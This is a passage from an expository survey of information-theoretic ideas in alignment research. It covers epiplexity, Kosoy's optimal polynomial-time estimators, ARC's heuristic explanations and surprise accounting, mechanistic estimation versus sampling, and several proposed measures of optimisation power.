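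Finzi and colleagues also tested the effect of data order by training networks of up to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of chess games. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final board, and the other put the board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder than the reverse, which is routine. With enough compute, the board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. They then fine-tuned 10-million-parameter models on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The board-first model did about as well as the moves-first model on hard chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

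When some of the causes of its data are hidden, a network may have to learn more than the program that generated the data contains, such as how to infer the hidden part, which the program never does. In one test, the group ran rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hid up to 5 of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum, but the compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. Epiplexity also grew. In an easier test, a random table gave the probability of each of 8 symbols following another, and the network saw part of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols. When the table was partly hidden, the network had to look up some probabilities and infer others from the sequence, and its epiplexity was higher than when it saw all of the table or none.

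More compute can also reduce epiplexity. When networks directly predicted the final row after 64 steps of rule 54, their epiplexity at first rose with their compute budget. Past a certain budget, networks that wrote out every fourth row did better, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a short program but a lot of computing. An observer with less compute has to use a longer list of recurring patterns and what happens when they collide.

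Mathematics may work in the same way. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (kothasuhas, 2026) considers all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can list them by trying every string, so they contain negligible structure for a learner with unlimited computing. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores reusable pieces of mathematics.

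On real datasets of 5 billion tokens each, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, chess came next and small greyscale images came last. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. The estimates for larger datasets use published scaling laws, which predict the loss from model size and the amount of data. In the limit of unlimited compute, they are about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text and about 5 billion for a trillion pixels of 32-by-32 images. The estimated randomness in the text is about 2.7 trillion bits.

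Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely. As further evidence, they reanalysed an existing method that favours the training data on which loss is falling fastest. The method had improved results on seven test tasks for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 125 billion tokens, and they found that it had also raised epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.05) between epiplexity and average test performance across five models, each trained on a different type of text.

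The link with transfer is a correlation based on only five data points. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it is relevant to a given task. The estimates also depend on the network architecture and training method, since a better program might find a shorter description. The automata results are more convincing because the generating rule is known and the measure separates cases that are nearly the same under both classical theories.

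### Optimal estimators

Meanwhile, alignment researchers had been working on the probabilities themselves. In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, proposed a theory of the best estimates a fast algorithm can give. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presented it as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel published a journal version in 2020.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet on whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. Mental arithmetic shows it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 22%. Ruling out 7, 11 and 13 as divisors would raise it to nearly a third, and continuing through 269 would raise it to about 63%. The next prime, 271, divides the number, so the probability falls to zero.

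To define the best estimate, Kosoy uses a series of probability distributions over questions, one for each size k, and a function f that gives the true answer to each question as 0 or 1. An estimator P must run in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other such estimator Q,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible. Squared error rewards honest probabilities, since someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be 1 minimises the expected error by saying 0.7. One-way functions supply questions about single bits of their inputs for which the constant 1/2 is optimal.

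Optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Kosoy proved that, under suitable conditions, they are calibrated, they add up for mutually exclusive properties, and dividing one by another gives a conditional probability. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also agree closely, as Benson-Tilsen hoped good predictors would, but only on average over the questions, not on each one.

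Conditional estimates can make sense even when the condition is false. If it is hard enough to tell that a question lacks some property, the estimate for that question given the property is still well defined, up to a small average difference. Averaging logical information over possible outputs requires such estimates.

Kosoy also gave an explicit method for "samplable" problems, in which a fast program can generate random questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, if the question is whether the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in 3, a program can pick two primes, multiply them and record whether the smaller one ends in 3. The method runs every program of up to l bits on l^4 such examples and uses the program with the lowest squared error. With l = 20, it runs about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples. Since l grows logarithmically with the size of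 the problem, the total time remains polynomial. The resulting estimates are optimal in a somewhat weaker sense than the inequality above requires.

### One digit of π

None of these measures assigns 1 bit of uncertainty to the 10^100th binary digit of π, although that seems to be the right value. The table compares this digit with the generator's output for a random seed and for a fixed but secret seed. Values are in bits, and c stands for small constants, including the length of G's program.

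| Measure | Output of G, random seed | Output of G, fixed seed | One digit of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | at most 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | at most 128 + c | at most 128 + c | c |
| Yao and HILL entropy | about 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| V-entropy, all efficient predictors | about 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-bounded entropy H_T | about 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Epiplexity S_T | c | at most 128 + c | c |

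The measures are zero because each definition picks the best program in a class, without accounting for how anyone would find it. For the digit, either "print 0" or "print 1" is a perfect predictor. For the fixed seed, one program has the right seed built in. When the seed is random, no short program can contain every possible seed, and the measures work as intended.

Kosoy concludes that a problem with one question of each size has an optimal estimator only if a fast algorithm can already solve it. For example, question k might be to find the 2^k-th binary digit of π. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as the program that always answers 0 and the one that always answers 1. At each k, one of these programs is exactly right, so the estimator must be almost exactly right at every k. Answering 1/2 is therefore not optimal, even though it seems reasonable.

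If the question instead asks for a digit at a random position between 2^k and 2^(k+1), the trick no longer works, and 1/2 is plausibly optimal. Proving this would mean showing that no fast algorithm can predict such digits any better. The probability then applies to the range of positions, which someone has to choose.

Kosoy openly accepts that the theory covers classes of questions and leaves out isolated sentences. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a known time, but it is much less clear to Kosoy what a probability for "there are no odd perfect numbers" would mean, since nobody can say in advance how long that might take to settle. Finzi and colleagues likewise define their measures for random variables. They considered a version for single strings, based on an older measure called sophistication, which is the length of the model in a near-shortest two-part code. Adding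 a time limit makes this version useless, because a short interpreter with a built-in timeout can serve as the model for every string, leaving all the content to the data part. Every string then gets the same small constant.

Others have tried to measure single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of usable information, which compares the log-probability of one answer with and without the input. The measure is negative when the model would have done better by ignoring the input. Choosing the models still requires a family of models to choose from and a distribution of examples. Kosoy also mentions work by Lutz that uses betting strategies to define when a single sequence looks random to a polynomial-time observer. This definition needs no distribution over questions, but it applies only to infinite sequences.

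Logical induction assigns a probability to every sentence, but its guarantees do not constrain the probability of any one digit on any one day. A probability for a single fact can be justified only by treating the fact as a member of some class, and the choice of class can matter a great deal, as the licence plate example shows. Researchers must likewise choose a class of comparable circuits before they can call a single circuit's behaviour surprising.

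## Counting bits of surprise in a deterministic computation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate properties of fully specified computations, such as how often a neural network would do something catastrophic. A proof would settle such a question, but it would have to account for every way the parts of the network might interact, which ARC's researchers think is unrealistic for large networks.

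The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in June 2024, describes a test of the proof approach on a small transformer. Checking every input proved the exact accuracy, but the proof was very long. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, because each interaction they left unanalysed added an error term that had to be bounded by its worst case. ARC's own analysis of the same network approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy.

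ARC calls such an analysis a heuristic explanation. It assumes that a computation has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and it can be revised when someone points out more.

### The presumption of independence

The basic rule comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how A and B are related, we should multiply the estimates to get the probability of both. More generally, the default estimate of E[XY] is E[X]E[Y]. Mathematicians already reason this way, and the paper credits Terence Tao with stating the rule explicitly in 2012.

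The main example is counting twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this probability over every x below a billion gives an estimate of about 2.6 million pairs.

Now suppose someone points out that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because the chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, not the 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that independence would give. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring the estimate to about 3.43 million. The actual count is 3,424,506.

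The same rule can be badly wrong. It predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability allows for bad luck but not for relations that nobody has noticed yet. Some of these relations are hard to spot. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the rule predicts about three solutions in positive whole numbers with a and b up to a million, and it gives probability 1 to at least one existing somewhere, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this identity. Since there are no small solutions, the probability drops from 1 to 0.

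To make the rule precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They want six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up in the way that averages do.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, so is the estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
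- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- The estimator multiplies its estimates for two quantities if no argument relates them.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. The simplest candidate for Boolean circuits treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one of their examples, a circuit with three inputs outputs 1 for two of the eight possible input combinations, or 25% of the time. The simple method gives 30/64, or 47%, because it ignores the fact that two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate method tracks whichever correlations someone points out, but it often returns probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

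Even a perfect estimator's estimates would sometimes get worse as it learned more. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate away from it. Someone who picks arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed, as they would with the reasoners that condition on true theorems.

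Logical induction doesn't fill this gap. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above, although it would eventually give weight to such arguments if predictions based on them kept turning out to be good.

### Surprise accounting on a circuit

Hilton's post proposes a way to measure how good a heuristic explanation is. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The total surprise of an explanation has two parts:

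total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part grows each time the explanation relies on something that just happens to be true, such as a gate being one type rather than another. The second part is how improbable the behaviour is given the explanation.

The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The top half combines eight inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value is left. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

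| What the explanation points out | Bits spent | Chance of TRUE on each input | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. The final gate could have been an AND, so noticing that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each of the 256 outputs now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

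The places where a NOT could go in the two halves form 15 matching pairs, including the two wires into the final gate. In the 8 pairs next to the inputs, exactly one place has a NOT. In the other 7, either both places have one or neither does. Each pair could have matched or differed, so this pattern takes 15 bits to specify.

Because of the pattern, matching wires in the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and halves at each layer of gates. It is preserved when two matching gates are of different types and is zero on average when they are of the same type. After three layers it is −0.125, which raises the chance that the final OR outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. This saves just over 15 bits, barely more than the number needed to state the explanation.

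It becomes useful once we also notice that the 7 pairs of matching gates each consist of one AND and one OR. This adds 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, which turn the negation of an AND into an OR of negations and vice versa, the bottom half is the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise is left.

The figure of 23 bits matches how Hilton built the circuit. He chose the 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs of the top half at random, copied that half in negated form, and joined the two halves with an OR. A circuit of this shape has 45 two-way choices, 15 for the gate types and 30 for the NOTs, and the pattern fixes 23 of them. According to ARC, there is no reason to expect a better explanation when the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. Hilton allowed that the construction might be redundant in some way.

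A shorter explanation is possible. De Morgan's laws let us push every NOT in such a circuit back to the inputs without changing any output. This works for all circuits of this kind, so it adds no surprise. The remaining surprise comes from noticing 8 pairs of opposite inputs, 7 pairs of opposite gates and the final OR, for a total of 16 bits. The builder had fixed more choices than the result required, so matching the builder's effort did not guarantee the shortest explanation.

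### Proofs, description length and the reference class

ARC compares the two kinds of surprise to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Surprise accounting has the advantage of measuring both kinds in bits, so they can be added. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, and the brute-force proof has 256 cases to check. The 23-bit explanation also amounts to a proof, but the 107-bit ones do not. For a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation would probably be that its output looks random, which nobody expects to prove.

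The sum also resembles a two-part code, but it has a different purpose. If the data are the 256 inputs with their outputs, the model with the shortest total description is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original 15-gate circuit behaves the same way. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and counts the coincidences in it.

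In practice, nobody will have checked every input, so Hilton suggests finding the best explanation for a sample of outputs and then working out what it implies about the rest. If the circuit has output TRUE on m different inputs, the explanation based on the final OR totals 1 + 0.415m bits, while the one based on the full pattern still totals 23. The full pattern becomes the better explanation once m reaches 54, and it implies that the other 202 outputs are also TRUE.

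The main objection is that these figures all depend on a reference class, the set of circuits that the given one might have been. Hilton's counts assume that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and that each wire is equally likely to have a NOT or not have one. If XOR gates were as likely as the other two, the explanation that takes 23 bits would take about 32. If the class contained only circuits made by copying and negating one half, the pattern would add no bits, and the total would be one bit, for the final OR.

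Hilton agreed that the choice was arbitrary and an obstacle to a formal theory, and said that the problem remained unresolved. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from October 2024, calls surprise accounting an informal framework "with many missing details". The difficulty is similar to choosing a class for the 10^100th digit of π, but it seems worse here because a trained network has no natural set of alternatives, while the digits in nearby positions are at least an obvious candidate for π.

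### Estimates of later estimates

One way to make progress without choosing a reference class is to ask how an estimator's answers should fit together. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes two conditions. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The first condition, iterated estimation, is that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

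The estimate with more arguments is itself the output of a computation, so one can predict it before seeing the extra arguments. The condition requires this prediction to equal the current estimate. In the example with A, B and C, a proof that A = 1 gives an estimate of 1 for the sum. A further proof about B will change the estimate to 0 or 2, but before the estimator has that proof, it must predict a later estimate of 1. The other condition, error orthogonality, requires, roughly, that the error in an estimate look unrelated to anything the estimator could have worked out from the same arguments.

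Ordinary conditional expectations satisfy both conditions. The conditions limit how an estimator may revise its estimates, but they don't determine what its initial estimates should be.

### Do outrageous coincidences always have a reason?

Heuristic explanations would not be very useful if computations often behaved in surprising ways for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there ought to be some explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

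The principle is not meant to cover every small coincidence. Hilton suggests judging coincidences by how many bits it takes to state them. Ten bits can describe about a thousand different coincidences, and if each has a 1% probability, about ten will happen by chance.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads C and a string of advice, such that

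- if P(C) is true, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

To see how surprising P(C) is, take n = 10. There are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros. If C scrambles its inputs at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or roughly 1,477 bits of surprise. In general the chance is about e^(−2^n). A circuit that flips every bit has the property, but its obvious structure explains why. The conjecture is that whenever P(C) holds, advice can point out a structure that explains it.

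Earlier versions of the conjecture failed. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed because V could test such a circuit on a few random inputs without any advice, and because many natural kinds of random circuit output the same value on almost all inputs.

If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every propositional tautology would then have a short proof in some efficiently checkable system, which most complexity theorists doubt. The actual conjecture lets V wrongly accept some circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one further assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms of itself.

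ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith in this way of explaining neural networks and change direction. For now, the conjecture gives ARC a precise statement of what it is betting on, and the evidence for it is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

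### Full understanding of tiny networks

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC uses surprise accounting to define full understanding of a network as having an estimate of its performance whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

The smallest network it analyses has 10 parameters. It reads two random numbers and reports the position of the smaller one, with an error about once in 13,000 tries. It chooses by comparing two output scores, and the difference between these is a linear function of the two numbers in each of six regions. The analysis spends

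- 14 bits on the signs of the parameters and the rough sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits on which of the two numbers has more weight in four of the regions;
- 22 bits on the other two regions, where the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

These facts predict the error rate almost exactly, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training probably had to tune the weights in those last two regions to be nearly equal. The judgement is plausible but rests on a guess about training, since nobody counted the bits of optimisation.

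Checking every region works only for tiny networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon need more bits than the network's weights contain. The researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis of a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers, and they think they more or less understand the network.

ARC's researchers intend their method for large language models, but it did not succeed on a network of 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number so far, and others do the same while leaving out a recent number. They learned enough from this to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate, but not to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights.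 ARC says that even matching the efficiency of random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly judged its estimates by how accurate they are for a given amount of computing, a more practical standard. The obvious alternative to ARC's methods is sampling, where you run a network on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states a "matching sampling principle", which holds that a "mechanistic" method with suitable advice about a network's structure should be at least as accurate as sampling for any given amount of computing. The advice can be at most a constant factor longer than the network's description. It also can't just contain the answer, because the method has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

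"Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2^n. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n until it was given an explanation of the pattern.

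This caution would be a handicap if there were no other information, but knowing the structure can more than make up for it when the event is rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

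Early results on rare events were mixed. ARC's October 2024 overview reports that a method based on heuristic explanations beat simple sampling on small language models, but did not beat a search for inputs that trigger the rare output.

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. Its method calculates the averages and covariances of the neurons' values in each layer from those in the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. It can also include higher-order cumulants, statistics that describe how three or more values vary together. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order K, which extends the presumption of independence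 from pairs of quantities to larger groups.

For networks of fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. Wu and colleagues proved that, when the required error is small enough, the best version of their method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers activation functions (the rule each neuron applies to its input) that are polynomials. In experiments with a standard non-polynomial function and a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

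The method was especially good at estimating small probabilities. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, it kept its typical error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods from ARC that are competitive with sampling on random logic problems and on the permanents of random matrices.

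Random weights also remove the difficulty about reference classes, because the researchers know exactly which distribution the weights came from. Training changes that distribution in ways nobody can write down. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and the method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only while the weights are random.

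*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests that, for trained networks, the advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This would compress the weights efficiently, much like a two-part code in which the distribution is the model. Finding the distribution is the hard part. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

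Winer also points out that the finished weights may not be enough to recover a network's structure. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient analysis could recover the structure from them. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

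## Optimisation measured in bits

ARC's definition of fully understanding a network refers to the bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed measuring optimisation in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He used "optimisation" for any process that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others.

### The share of outcomes at least as good

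Yudkowsky's measure needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a baseline, which is a probability distribution over what would happen without any optimisation. If the actual outcome is x, the optimisation power is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(a random outcome from the baseline is at least as good as x).

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because a random outcome would do at least that well a quarter of the time.

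Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimiser, since the outcome would be very surprising without one. But a reader of his post pointed out that if any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose someone puts ten books in alphabetical order. If the baseline is a random shuffle, there are about 3.6 million possible orders and the result scores 21.8 bits. If only the order of two neighbouring books was in doubt, the same result scores 1 bit. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why some people see no progress in AI. They give a high baseline probability to any solution that a person would find obvious, so a program that finds it scores almost no bits.

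Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, raised two objections to the baseline. The first was that an observer who knows exactly how an optimiser works is never surprised by its results, so every score would drop to zero. The reply was that the baseline describes a world without the optimiser, not what the observer believes. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that a theory of optimisation should explain why getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but Yudkowsky's measure takes the two probabilities as given.

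### Utility as description length

An ordering shows which outcomes are better, but not by how much. A utility function u does both, and John Wentworth found a way to express the maximisation of expected utility in bits. Assume there are finitely many outcomes, and define a probability distribution

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y).

Each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability under q. The best code for q uses log 1/q(x) = log Z − u(x) bits to describe x. If an action leads to outcomes with distribution p_a, the expected description length is therefore log Z − E[u]. Since Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility gives the shortest expected description.

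The expected length also equals H(p_a) + D(p_a‖q), the entropy of the outcomes plus their relative entropy with respect to q. Wentworth interprets this to mean that an agent maximising utility makes the world more predictable and makes it resemble a particular model.

The two aims can conflict. If three outcomes have utilities 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities under q are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An action that reproduces q gives 1.38 bits of entropy and zero relative entropy, while one that guarantees the best outcome gives zero entropy and 0.81 bits of relative entropy. The agent prefers the guarantee, although the result looks less like q. The agent's aim reduces to making the world resemble q only if the entropy is fixed. Wentworth showed that one can always fix the entropy in the model by adding variables that record every source of randomness the agent might have used.

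*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the equivalence does not give a natural scale. The number of bits one action saves over another is the difference in their expected utilities, so multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the saving by ten without changing any of the agent's choices.

The result also doesn't identify agents, because it starts with a utility function and describes the same preferences in another way. It doesn't prove the larger claim Wentworth was aiming for, that any system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process.

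### Optimisation as entropy reduction

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* describes optimisation as a reduction in uncertainty about a system's state. Building materials may start scattered in many ways, but they always end up as the house in the architect's plans. Similarly, if a ball is equally likely to start in any of 1,024 places in a valley and always ends up in the lowest, the entropy of its position falls from 10 bits to 0.

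The laws of physics require the entropy that optimisation removes from one place to go somewhere else. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world survives. Forcing the switch to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about it and releases at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Optimisation in this sense moves entropy from variables people care about, such as the switch, to variables they don't, such as the photon.

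Entropy doesn't measure which outcome occurs, so a chess player who reliably got checkmated in the same position would reduce it as much as one who reliably won. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair therefore keeps Yudkowsky's ordering. Altair says that optimisation occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering over time, and measures the change as the later state's score minus the earlier one's. If three coins are ordered by the number of heads, three heads scores 3 bits and one head scores 0.19, so turning over the two tails gains 2.81 bits. In the valley, the ball gains 8.56 bits on average instead of 10, because a random starting place already has an average score of 1.44 bits.

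Altair's main example is a set of probes that land on a cloud-covered planet and roll into craters. Someone who knows only that the planet is round would be surprised to find the probes clustered together, but someone with a map of the craters would not. Altair accepts that there is no single correct baseline. Altair also regards agents as a special kind of optimiser, and thinks one should understand optimisers in general first.

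### Six conditions that conflict

Shannon's entropy follows from a short list of conditions. In a second post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a similar list for optimisation. Their measure compares the baseline distribution p with the distribution p_a that an action produces, given a utility function u. They wanted it to

1. change continuously with p, p_a and u;
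2. stay the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number;
3. stay the same if a constant is added to all utilities;
4. be zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged;
5. be higher for actions with higher expected utility;
6. give a random mixture of two actions the average of their scores.

They also wanted the measure to reveal something that expected utility does not. But they proved that any measure with all six properties is expected utility on a different scale, with its zero at the baseline. One such measure is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes.

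The table shows which conditions several proposals meet.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yudkowsky's measure, weighted by utility | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Wentworth's saving in code length | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Altair's 2012 proposal | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
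| Garrabrant's least disturbance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Yudkowsky's measure fails condition 5 because it ignores how much utilities differ. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely at baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2, but scores 0.79 bits.

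The weighted version measures the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a terrible outcome to the list, even an impossible one, can change the score a great deal. With the same three outcomes, the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises this to 1.58 bits, almost exactly Yudkowsky's original score, because the differences between the real outcomes then hardly affect the score. Altair's 2012 proposal amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. A rise from 1 to 2 then scores 1, but adding 9 to every utility reduces that score to 0.1.

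Scott Garrabrant suggested measuring the smallest change to the baseline that would achieve at least as good a result. For an action that improves on the baseline, the score is the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of p_a. A second term handles actions that make things worse. If the baseline gives a 50% chance of success and an action raises it to 90%, the score is 0.74 bits. Tossing a coin to choose between this action and doing nothing gives a 70% chance of success and scores 0.13 bits. This is less than half of 0.74, so condition 6 fails.

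MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think this drawback may be acceptable. A more awkward consequence is that an action that guarantees success scores infinity, because the formula then divides by a probability of zero. If the two distributions were swapped, the action would score 1 bit, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure.

### Kosoy's comparison with random policies

So far the ordering or utility function has been given. An observer trying to detect a goal in an unfamiliar system has to infer it from behaviour, but every behaviour fits at least one utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else.

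Vanessa Kosoy's answer was to penalise goals for the length of their descriptions. Kosoy's measure applies to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions after any history of observations. For a fixed utility function U and prior ζ over environments, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies in place of outcomes. It depends on how unlikely a random policy is to do at least as well as the observed one, when each policy has probability proportional to 2^(−C), where C is its complexity in bits.

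The full definition subtracts the cost of U and ζ. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy that does at least as well has a complexity of at least

C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g,

where ζ₀ is a prior that favours simple environments, and the relative entropy serves as the complexity of ζ. If the goal and the prior cost 50 bits together and the simplest policy that does as well costs 300, the policy scores at least 250 bits. A utility function that merely lists the policy's own behaviour costs about as much as the policy, so it earns a score near zero.

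In this version, complexity has to include computing time. Otherwise, the program "find the best policy for U and ζ" would be barely more complex than the descriptions of U and ζ. Kosoy adds the logarithms of the time used, so that searching through 2^n possibilities adds roughly as much complexity as storing n bits. The rules of chess are short, but playing well takes a long program or a long search, so a strong chess program can have a high score. Kosoy also found a version that ignores computing time, but a perfectly goal-directed policy is uncomputable in that version.

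Kosoy conjectured that random processes are unlikely to produce high scores, and that policies with high enough scores have well-defined goals. Kosoy later thought the formal version of the second conjecture was probably false as written. Kosoy also left open how hard the score is to calculate.

### Goals as predictions
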